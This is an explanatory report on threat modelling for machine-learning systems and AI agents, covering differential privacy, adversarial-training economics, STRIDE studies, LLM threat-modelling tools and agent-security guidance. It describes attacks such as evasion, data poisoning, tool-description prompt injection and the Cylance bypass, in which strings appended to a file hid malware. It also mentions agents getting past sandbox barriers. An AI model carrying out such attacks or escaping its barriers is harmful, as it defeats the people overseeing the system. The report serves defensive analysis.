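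Noor and colleagues caution that a more adaptive attack, or more attempts, might still extract something. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the result suggests, because it applies to one training example at a time. For a phone number that occurs in 50 examples, the limit rises to as much as 50 × 5 = 250, which is too high to guarantee any protection. The models still didn't reveal those phone numbers in the experiments, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't rule it out.

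The fourth model was VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and counts a sequence that appears twice as two sequences. A test using about a million samples of its training data found no sign that the model had memorised any of them. On standard benchmarks it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company that applies differential privacy only when it fine-tunes a model avoids much of that loss in performance, but does nothing about what the model memorised in its original training.

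Raff and colleagues class leaks of training data as "solvable" because differential privacy exists, and mention that the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it. Those uses mostly concern statistics about large numbers of people, where the noise that differential privacy adds averages out. For language models, "solvable" looks too optimistic unless the team can accept the loss of accuracy. Before using differential privacy, the team should check whether the model needs the sensitive details. If a support chatbot doesn't need customers' phone numbers, staff can delete them before training.

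Two products labelled "differential privacy" may offer different protection. NIST wrote guidelines on the subject partly because the lack of standards made vendors' promises hard to judge. It helps to ask a vendor what ε is, what counts as one record, and which stages of training the guarantee covers.

### Approval, rollback and narrower permissions

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that an agent ask for confirmation before any high-stakes or irreversible action. It also warns that users who click through such requests without reading them create an "illusion of oversight".

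Asking a person for approval less often can help. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them irreversible. A person who spends 15 seconds reviewing each action will need 50 minutes a day and will probably stop reading the requests. If the agent asks only about the four irreversible actions, the person can spend two minutes on each and finish in eight minutes.

A team can also make more of the actions reversible. Software can keep deleted files in a bin for a month, or hold outgoing mail for ten minutes. Staff can then undo a mistake if they notice it before the files are erased or the mail is sent.

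Narrower permissions reduce the harm from anything the reviewer misses. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents that browse in a "logged out" mode, without the user's passwords, and controls that give an agent one-time access to sensitive information. An organisation can also try an unfamiliar tool in a sandbox before connecting it to real data. Withdrawing permissions after every task is safer still, but inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every morning from the user's inbox.

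### When is a robust model worth training?

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. At each step, the computer alters the training inputs to make the model as wrong as possible, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], where ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the input and ε its maximum size, as in the earlier description of evasion. (Neither has anything to do with the ε and δ of differential privacy.)

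Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust training. It costs money and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, because the model can no longer use clues that are helpful but easy to fake. If attacks are rare, the organisation has to deal with those extra mistakes every day and gets little benefit from the training.

They compare the expected cost of errors with and without robust training. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that robust training loses. Let k be the cost of an attack error divided by the cost of an ordinary error. They assume, pessimistically, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model errs at the same rate, 1 − A + z, on attacks and on ordinary inputs. The two models then cost the same when

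(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp = (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model's cost, counted in ordinary errors. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides and collecting the terms gives

kp(A − z) = (1 − p)z

Robust training prevents attack errors worth kp(A − z) and causes extra ordinary errors worth (1 − p)z. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

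z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

When both kinds of error cost the same, k = 1 and this becomes z = Ap. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, robust training may cost at most 0.95 points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. (Two of the paper's later equations have slips, a missing z and a minus sign that should be a plus, but its results for equal costs are correct.)

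The paper also says that robust training helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. The formula gives the opposite result, since z increases with A. A robust version of an inaccurate classifier would still misclassify many attacks.

### One classifier in two deployments

Suppose the museum and the picture-sharing website both use a classifier that is 95% accurate. For simplicity, suppose also that an attack error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one in both places (k = 10).

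The museum's archive is closed, so attacks are very rare. If one picture in 10,000 is an attack (p = 0.01%), the break-even is

z = 10 × 0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.9999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0009

Robust training may therefore cost the museum about 0.09 points of accuracy. On the website, where one upload in 100 is an attack (p = 1%), it may cost

z = 10 × 0.01 × 0.95 / (0.99 + 0.1) ≈ 0.087

or 8.7 points, more than 90 times as much.

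The difference is easier to see with a particular robust model. Suppose one is available that loses 3.5 points, so it is 91.5% accurate. For every 100,000 pictures, the costs are as follows, counted in ordinary errors:

| Deployment | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Museum archive | 5,000 + 100 from attacks = 5,100 | 8,499 + 9 from attacks = 8,508 |
| Public website | 4,950 + 10,000 from attacks = 14,950 | 8,415 + 850 from attacks = 9,265 |

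The robust model would cut the website's costs by more than a third and raise the museum's by two thirds. The museum would break even with it only if an attack error cost about 380 times as much as an ordinary one.

The website's 8.7 points depend on every attack succeeding against the ordinary model. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a system succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. If a share s of attacks succeeds, the left side of the first equation has kps in place of kp, and the break-even becomes

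z = kp(s − (1 − A)) / (1 − p + kp)

With s = 1/3, the website could accept a loss of only about 2.6 points, so the model that loses 3.5 points would no longer be worthwhile. A team that doesn't know how often attacks succeed therefore can't tell whether the website needs a robust model, though the museum's answer is the same either way.

The value of p is also hard to measure. The paper recommends that staff carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check n inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. A sample of 300 with no attacks is therefore enough to rule out a p of 1% or more, but ruling out 0.01% takes 30,000. The method also depends on staff recognising the attacks in the sample. The museum's low figure therefore has to rest mainly on evidence that its archive is closed.

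### What robust training costs to run

The formula so far leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimated that training an ordinary model can cost up to $100,000 and that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. More recent measurements on image models are much lower.

*Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a widely used image model called ResNet-50. One pass through the training data took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with adversarial training, 6.4 times as long. On one consumer graphics card, a full run of 100 passes would take about three and a half hours instead of half an hour. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) roughly halved the time of the standard adversarial method by being selective about the training examples, from 230 minutes to 114 on one dataset.

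*Generalist++* (2025) notes that the amount of computing required has limited adversarial training on large datasets. Its experiments on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, altered each picture in three steps instead of the ten used elsewhere in the paper.

Some defences avoid retraining by cleaning up each input before the model classifies it, which adds computing time to every prediction. In tests on handwritten digits, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that robust training took about twice as long as ordinary training, while a run-time defence slowed each prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds. If the website's 100,000 daily pictures took no longer to classify than those tiny digits, the run-time defence would increase computing time from less than three minutes a day to about 69 hours.

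To include the cost of training, let D be the extra cost divided by the number of predictions the model makes before the next retraining. Robust training is then worthwhile only if an ordinary error costs more than

D / (kpA − z(1 − p + kp))

Suppose ordinary training costs $100,000 and robust training costs 6.4 times as much, an extra $540,000. If the website retrains every 90 days, it spreads that extra cost over nine million pictures, or 6 cents each. To justify the expense, an ordinary error has to cost at least $1.06 if the robust model loses 3.5 points, or $4.93 if it loses 7.6.

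At the museum, the denominator is negative for either model, so robust training wouldn't be worthwhile no matter how much an error cost. For a small classifier that trains overnight on one graphics card, the main drawbacks are the lost accuracy and the engineers' time, and the computing hardly matters.

### Choosing the other defences

The museum doesn't need to limit access to the classifier or the rate of queries, since no outsider can reach it. The classifier's risks come from suppliers and drift. The museum should keep hashes of the model file and training pictures, a copy of the last version that worked, and a record of where the classifier filed each picture so that staff can move it back. The archivist's random checks will catch drift. If the museum opens its donation page, it has to either redo the calculation with a larger p or have a person look at donated pictures before the classifier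 files them.

The website should first address its free accounts and instant feedback. It could ask for a phone number at sign-up, lock an account after several refused uploads, and wait an hour before publishing pictures from new users, so that trolls learn more slowly. A person should approve every report to the police, because nobody can undo a police visit. The website needs signed labels and an earlier model to fall back on, in case a labelling firm is careless or dishonest. It needs differential privacy only if it trains on users' private pictures and the model could reveal something about them.

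These measures also weaken the case for a robust model. If they cut attacks from 1% of uploads to 0.2%, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls from 8.7 points to 1.9, even if every remaining attack succeeds. The strongest part of Raff and colleagues' argument is probably that cheaper defences lower p, often leaving too few attacks for robust training to justify its loss of accuracy.

### Robust models still make many mistakes under attack

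The break-even formula favours robust training by assuming that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on ordinary inputs. Measurements show that this assumption is false.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures but only 75.28% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, the figures for the most robust model were 78.80% and 62.12%.

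The formula can allow for this. If attacks succeed against the ordinary model with probability s and against the robust model with probability r, the break-even is

z = kp(s − r) / (1 − p)

The table applies this to Bunzel's averages, using the website's figures (k = 10 and p = 1%) and assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

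| Test | Robust models' accuracy under attack | Acceptable loss of accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 53.4% | 5.4 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), small change to every pixel | 32.1% | 3.2 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, smaller change to every pixel | 46.7% | 4.7 points | 8.5 points |

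The average robust model would be worthwhile in only one of the four tests, the one with the weakest attack. With the original formula's 8.7 points, it would have been worthwhile in three.

The averages include models from as early as 2018, and the best models do better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model could lose up to 7.6 points and still break even, and it trails the best ordinary model of any design by 5.9 points. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use an ordinary model of a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same design. But the gap on CIFAR-100 is so wide that closer matches are unlikely to eliminate it.

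*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that an average also doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack. Suppose a model withstands attacks on 90% of pictures, and a troll doesn't care which forbidden picture he posts. If he tries 20 of them, and each has an independent 10% chance of being vulnerable, he has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

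All four tests also limit the attacker to small changes, but the website's trolls have no reason to stay within that limit. If robust training doesn't help against the larger changes they make, r is close to s, the acceptable loss is close to zero, and the website would accept more ordinary mistakes for almost no benefit. Before adopting robust training, the website's engineers should test the model against what trolls actually do.

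Language models have a similar problem. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested a new form of robust training on several tasks. On a password-matching task, attacks that added a short string of text to the prompt still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 88% against an older method. The prompts in that task were unusually short, so the added text made up a large part of them. A method that trained directly on such attacks did better.

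### Attackers respond to defences

The formula also treats p as fixed, although attackers decide how often to attack. Evtimov and colleagues make a similar objection to robustness benchmarks, which hold the attacker's abilities constant while real attackers adapt.

Suppose an attack works a third of the time against the website's ordinary model and a tenth of the time against a robust one, and that tries are independent. A troll who can try as often as he likes will need three tries on average against the ordinary model and ten against the robust one. He gets his picture onto the site either way, so the robust model has only increased the number of attacks. The extra failed attacks also make it look more useful, because the website will record that it blocks 90% of them.

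Now suppose the website closes an account after three refused uploads, and opening a new one is more trouble than the troll thinks a picture is worth. His chance of success is 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70% against the ordinary model and 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% against the robust one. The robust model now prevents more than half of the attacks that would succeed against the ordinary model. A limit on tries should therefore come first, even for a website that also plans to train a robust model.

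Attackers may also go elsewhere, which lowers p, though they may come back when attacks get cheaper. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacks on the models will eventually become the easiest way in, so they recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans. Cheap AI help for attackers could make this happen sooner. A team should repeat the calculation whenever its estimate of p changes.

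### When the attacker has the model

The paper makes two main exceptions to its advice. One is for an organisation whose data or model has already been stolen, because the thieves can then take their time developing attacks on a copy. Its example is a face-recognition service that left its code and training data on a badly configured server where anyone could take them. Robust training should be part of the response to such a leak, although better basic security would have been cheaper.

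The other exception is a company that ships its model to users who can inspect its internals. Access and rate limits don't help here, since anyone with a copy can test attacks on it privately and as often as they like.

The antivirus product Cylance was in this position. It used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious, and anyone could install it at home. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber analysed the product and found that it was strongly biased in favour of a particular computer game. According to a copy of the firm's post in the AI Incident Database, the researchers could hide malicious software by adding a list of text strings to the end of the file. This worked for all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019, and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance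 Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at that rate, an attacker with little skill could keep trying until a file worked.

Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only practical remedies in this case, but BlackBerry used a broader set of fixes for its product Cylance. It added checks for tampering, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, and strengthened the model to detect when a few features had too much weight (BlackBerry, 2019). Only the last of these fixes resembles robust training.

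The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the repair to stop the known strings and make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, and it advised customers to add other kinds of detection, for example on their mail servers. So customers need the other layers even where the case for a robust model is strongest.

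The paper also argues that governments, banks and companies whose models many customers build on should make robustness a priority, because a successful attack on them is worth so much. It advises them to use what they know about the particular problem instead of relying only on general methods. One such design for detecting malicious software lets a file's contents raise its malice score but never lower it, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless strings to the end of the file. The attacker may still get through with a packing tool, which scrambles a program's contents until it runs. Raff and colleagues themselves describe packing as an easier way past antivirus software than any attack on the model.

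## How well does this analysis work in practice?

An outside firm found Cylance's weakness after customers had installed the product. Teams write threat models to find such problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. Researchers have mostly tested how often this works by giving students a system to analyse and marking their answers.

### Experiments with students

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams used STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, to analyse an online newspaper system. They drew a data-flow diagram, matched each element to the kinds of threat that could affect it, and worked through a catalogue of example threats. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and marked the teams' reports.

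The average team spent 25 person-hours on the task, about half of them writing up the results. It found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. This was 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking for threats. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls, and the rate fell to 0.5 an hour. Over the whole study, 19–24% of the threats that teams reported were wrong, and they missed 64–69% of those that applied.

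One student team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats. The students generally rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Those who found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more, so a team's sense that the analysis was easy is poor evidence that it was thorough.

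The experts counted every missed threat equally, even though a team that missed 39 minor ways to slow the website down may have done better than one that missed a single way to steal every subscriber's details. The study therefore doesn't show whether the students found the threats that mattered most. The count also leaves out any threats that were missing from the catalogue.

The study does contain weak evidence that the exercise is useful. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed that the system could tell who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. But there was no comparison group, and the teams might have improved on a second attempt without STRIDE.

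Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 students, mostly in pairs, analyse a diagram of a home-monitoring system. Some went through it one element at a time, and others one interaction at a time. Pairs using the element method found 2.5 correct threats an hour, and only 40% of the threats they reported were correct. For the interaction method, the figures were 3.57 and 43%. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either method.

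In the 2018 experiment that Mbaka and Tuma repeated, 110 students got 62% and 58% of threats right. These figures and the 81% from Scandariato and colleagues' first two years differ partly because the studies marked threats differently. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat wrong if the students left out its description, and one team had 63 of its 70 threats marked wrong.

Drawing the diagram may also help less than people think. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students to tell real threats from invented ones in a list. Students who already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components exchange messages, did no better when they also had a data-flow diagram, although they thought it was useful. But the study only tested how well students checked threats, and a diagram may help more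 with finding them.

Professionals may do better than students. Mbaka and Tuma mention a case study in which 25 practitioners used a different technique, borrowed from military planning, with very high accuracy, but a qualitative case study can't show how well they would have done without it. The student experiments also used ordinary software, so they provide little evidence of how well people find threats such as poisoning or prompt injection.

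### Language models that draft threat models

Many teams now ask a language model to write the first draft of a threat model. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports that, in tests on banking systems, less than 60% of the output of three existing tools was correct, and the tools found less than 30% of what they should have. A model fine-tuned for the task exceeded 70% on both measures.

Results in 2025 were mixed. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two biometric identification systems. The tools were especially weak at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models sometimes suggested plausible threats that weren't among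 the known ones, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's.

One weakness was that models had trouble following an attack past its first step. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models had to classify eavesdropping on a link inside a mobile network. Nearly all of them classified it only as information disclosure, although an eavesdropper could go on to impersonate someone or alter data. The same weakness would be serious when analyzing an agent, because a step that looks harmless, such as loading an image, can complete a data theft.

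The best recent result comes from Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested threat modeling tools on two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with security flaws for training, rather than comparing the tools with experts, who may miss flaws themselves. Each tool received only diagrams and descriptions. An expert then checked how many of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats it identified.

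| Tool | Cloud application | Banking application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 39 of 70 (56%) |

The banking application, which included an AI assistant for customers, had ten known flaws. ThreMoLIA covered all ten at its best settings, while Microsoft's tool covered none. Microsoft's tool takes its threats from a fixed library, so it can't identify a kind of attack that nobody has added to the library.

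Adamov and colleagues tested their own tool and didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every threat its makers could think of would have scored close to 100%. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications in training, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce that risk.

Merging the results of two settings found 58 of the 63 flaws in the banking application. Separately, the settings had missed 9 and 11 flaws. If their misses had been independent, they would have had only about 63 × (9/63) × (11/63) ≈ 1.6 misses in common, but they had 5. Running the same model again helps, but less than a second opinion from someone who makes different mistakes.

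The same problem arises when a model does the marking. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool whose drafts were scored by a panel of language models. A judge from a different model family gave scores within one grade of the panel's 97.6% of the time. *ThreatForest* acknowledges that this agreement can't reveal a blind spot that both families share, and Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests that such blind spots are common. The tool also includes a step in which a human expert flags false positives.

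That expert may not be paying attention. Shostack argues in *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that language models sound confident and write tedious text, which both persuades and bores readers. He doubts that chatbots will soon produce decent threat models, but he thinks a language model might do better than no threat model or one written by untrained people, which are often the right comparisons. Given how much the students missed, that seems likely. It is sensible for people to list the threats themselves before they read the model's draft, so that they don't just approve it.

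### Complaints about question lists

In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack welcomes Microsoft's 2019 question list but worries about when teams would use it. He objects that so many review questions suggest an audit, which a security adviser carries out just before launch, when fixing a problem may mean rebuilding part of the system. He would instead ask about the future, for example "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" He adds a question about what the team will do each time it takes on a new source of data.

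In the list's defence, Microsoft presented it as a supplement to its existing threat modelling, not a replacement. Shostack's rewording also keeps most of the questions and changes little except their tense, so his objection is mainly to how teams might use them. Using them early does make a large difference, because some steps, such as recording who supplied each label, are easy before launch and may be impossible afterwards.

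Shostack's other complaint is harder to answer. In one scenario from Microsoft's companion list of attacks, someone adds noise to an X-ray so that a model detects an abnormality. Microsoft describes the attacker as needing no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and noticed that the attacker would have to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, which requires write permission. On a website where anyone can upload a picture, the same attack needs no special privileges. A list of attacks can't establish which privileges an attacker needs without a description of the deployment.

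Long lists also produce noise. In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger analyzes Husky AI, a small website he built that detects whether a picture shows a husky. Microsoft's tool generated 96 threats from his diagram. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 16 hours. Rehberger says engineers commonly complain about this noise.

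He still finds the tool helpful, though nobody has to use it, because it suggests problems that people often forget. One example is repudiation, where someone replaces the model and denies it, and the team may be unable to prove who did it. He used facts about his own system to narrow the machine-learning threats to nine that he wanted to test. He accepted the risk that someone might read the model's weights, because he would have published them himself if the file hadn't been too large. Mislabelled uploads didn't matter because Husky AI doesn't learn from its users. But nothing stopped a stranger from submitting pictures until one fooled the model, so that threat stayed on the list.

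In 2020, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) produced an even more general list of 78 risks for machine-learning systems of any kind. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* describes the list as more like a library than a prompt. Some entries overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage, and others mix attacks with their consequences. Shostack suggests testing whether the list's intended readers can use it.

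Gary McGraw, one of its creators, defends the general approach in a BIML presentation, arguing that risks to a generic system "will almost certainly apply in any specific ML system". That may be true, but some risks that apply don't deserve much attention. Evasion is a risk for both the museum's classifier and the website's, but only the website has trolls likely to attempt it. A general list helps analysts remember risks, but they also need the five questions about the deployment to decide which to address first.

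### What the official guides ask

Recent official guides emphasise the deployment context. In the Map function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, an organisation describes a system's purpose, users and setting before measuring its risks. This function also covers components from other companies and effects on people who never use the system.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, so a model that screens job applicants can fall under the article when the same model sorting a museum's photographs does not. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed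 delaying it until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a company may need to check which date now applies to it.

On May 1, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents by cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers risks from components, connections to other systems and downstream use, according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance recommends threat modelling, gradual deployment, strict limits on privileges, and human approval for high-impact actions.

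On June 17, Singapore's cybersecurity agency finalised its own addendum on agents. The measures are voluntary (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* summarises the risk assessment, in which an organisation judges how autonomous the agent is and models the threats to it. The addendum suggests adding taint tracing of untrusted data, which would have led the museum to the stranger's text in its catalogue.

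The Frontier Model Forum's June brief is clearer than most about who should do what. It divides the work among model developers, organisations that deploy agents, tool suppliers, the outside sites agents visit, and users. A deployer can restrict an agent's permissions, for example, but only the developer can train the model to resist injections. This division is useful because each party may otherwise assume another has dealt with a problem, as Anthropic and Irregular did with internet access.

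All five guides consider more than the model, and all treat security as work that continues while the system is in use. They are less helpful on how much analysis is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes accidental harm mainly as harm to an agent's users, but the victims in the summer of 2026 were people who had nothing to do with the agents. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, though its wording on inputs that make a model err is probably broad enough to include it.

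There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of any of these guides. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that many problems in agent security still lack standard benchmarks. A test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give one group of engineers a guide and another group only the system's documentation, then count the known flaws each group found and the false alarms each raised. Until someone does this, the guides are best read as the considered opinion of experienced people.

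### When an analysis expires

Rehberger calls threats and mitigations "a moving target", because a defence that worked yesterday may not work today. A threat model can also go out of date when nobody has discovered a new attack, because the system it describes has changed. Four kinds of change are especially likely to invalidate one:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
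| New tool | The agent can't send data outside | The archivist's assistant gains web search |
| New data source | Staff control what the system reads | The museum opens its donation page |
| New consumer | Somebody can undo every error | The police start to receive the website's reports |
| More capable model | The agent can't get past the barriers around it | A test team switches to a newer model |

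A new model is the easiest change to miss because it goes into the same box on the diagram as the old one, whereas a new tool or data source adds an arrow. The AI Security Institute's acceptance of open internet access went out of date this way. A team should therefore repeat its analysis whenever it changes models, even for a routine upgrade from the same supplier.

Other changes happen outside the organisation, such as attackers getting better tools or a supplier being bought or broken into. No internal event will prompt a review in these cases, so the team also needs a fixed review date. The 2026 joint guidance recommends deploying agents in stages and continually assessing them against evolving threat models, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance on agentic*.

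### Recording the assumptions

A team can't redo the whole analysis after each change, so it needs to know which parts a change affects. STRIDE helps by having analysts list their assumptions at the start and use them to decide which threats apply. In the newspaper study, the students had to assume that the system didn't encrypt its communications, so they could ignore every attack on encryption. If the publisher later added encryption, those attacks would become relevant, but a reader couldn't tell that from a report that didn't state the assumption.

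Assumptions can change the result a lot. One student team assumed that the newspaper had unlimited storage, which ruled out some ways to overload it. Another assumed that the newspaper shared its storage with other systems, which added ways for data to leak. Scandariato and colleagues accepted both assumptions because the teams had written them down and justified them. They also traced many of the students' errors to misread assumptions, so assumptions should be worded plainly enough that someone who wasn't at the meeting can understand them.

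The website's record might include these entries:

| Assumption | What depends on it | What would make it false | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the upload blocker and three other listed programs read the scores | The threshold for blocking | A request for access from another team | The classifier's lead engineer |
| A new account costs a troll more effort than a picture is worth | The limit of three refused uploads | A jump in sign-ups from similar phone numbers | The head of moderation |
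| The labelling firm checks its staff | Using its labels without a second opinion | A new owner, or a rise in disagreements between labellers | The data manager |

Some of these checks can run automatically. A script inside a sandbox can try to reach the internet every night and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Software can compare a tool's description with the version the team approved and disconnect the tool if the text has changed. Rehberger recommends keeping threats in the same tracking system that engineers use for bugs, where somebody owns each one and others can see whether it is still open. For many of the threats, he also notes how a red team (people who attack a system to test it) could check that the defence works.

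Teams usually know much less about components they have bought than about those they built. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) proposes that teams state and justify their security assumptions about bought components even when they can't see inside them. The paper also suggests recording what an attacker could do to each kind of asset, such as inputs, training data or model weights. When somebody publishes a new attack, the team can then check whether anyone has the access it requires, instead of analysing the whole product again.

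Some attacks on agents change the description of a tool, which the model reads along with its other input. A team that has recorded that an outside company can edit its tool's description will see at once that it is exposed to these attacks. The method depends on a complete record, and a team that left the description out of its record would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Good records also make frequent reviews practical. If a system changes 40 times a year and a full analysis takes 25 hours, as it did for the average student team in the first two years, repeating the analysis after every change would take 1,000 hours. If an engineer can instead check each change against the recorded assumptions in ten minutes, and only four changes need a five-hour partial review, the total is about 27 hours.

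An incident should also trigger a review, even if no one has deliberately changed anything. If OpenAI had recorded "sandboxes can't exchange messages" as an assumption and named someone to tell if it failed, the June 2026 alert might have led to a review of the whole environment.
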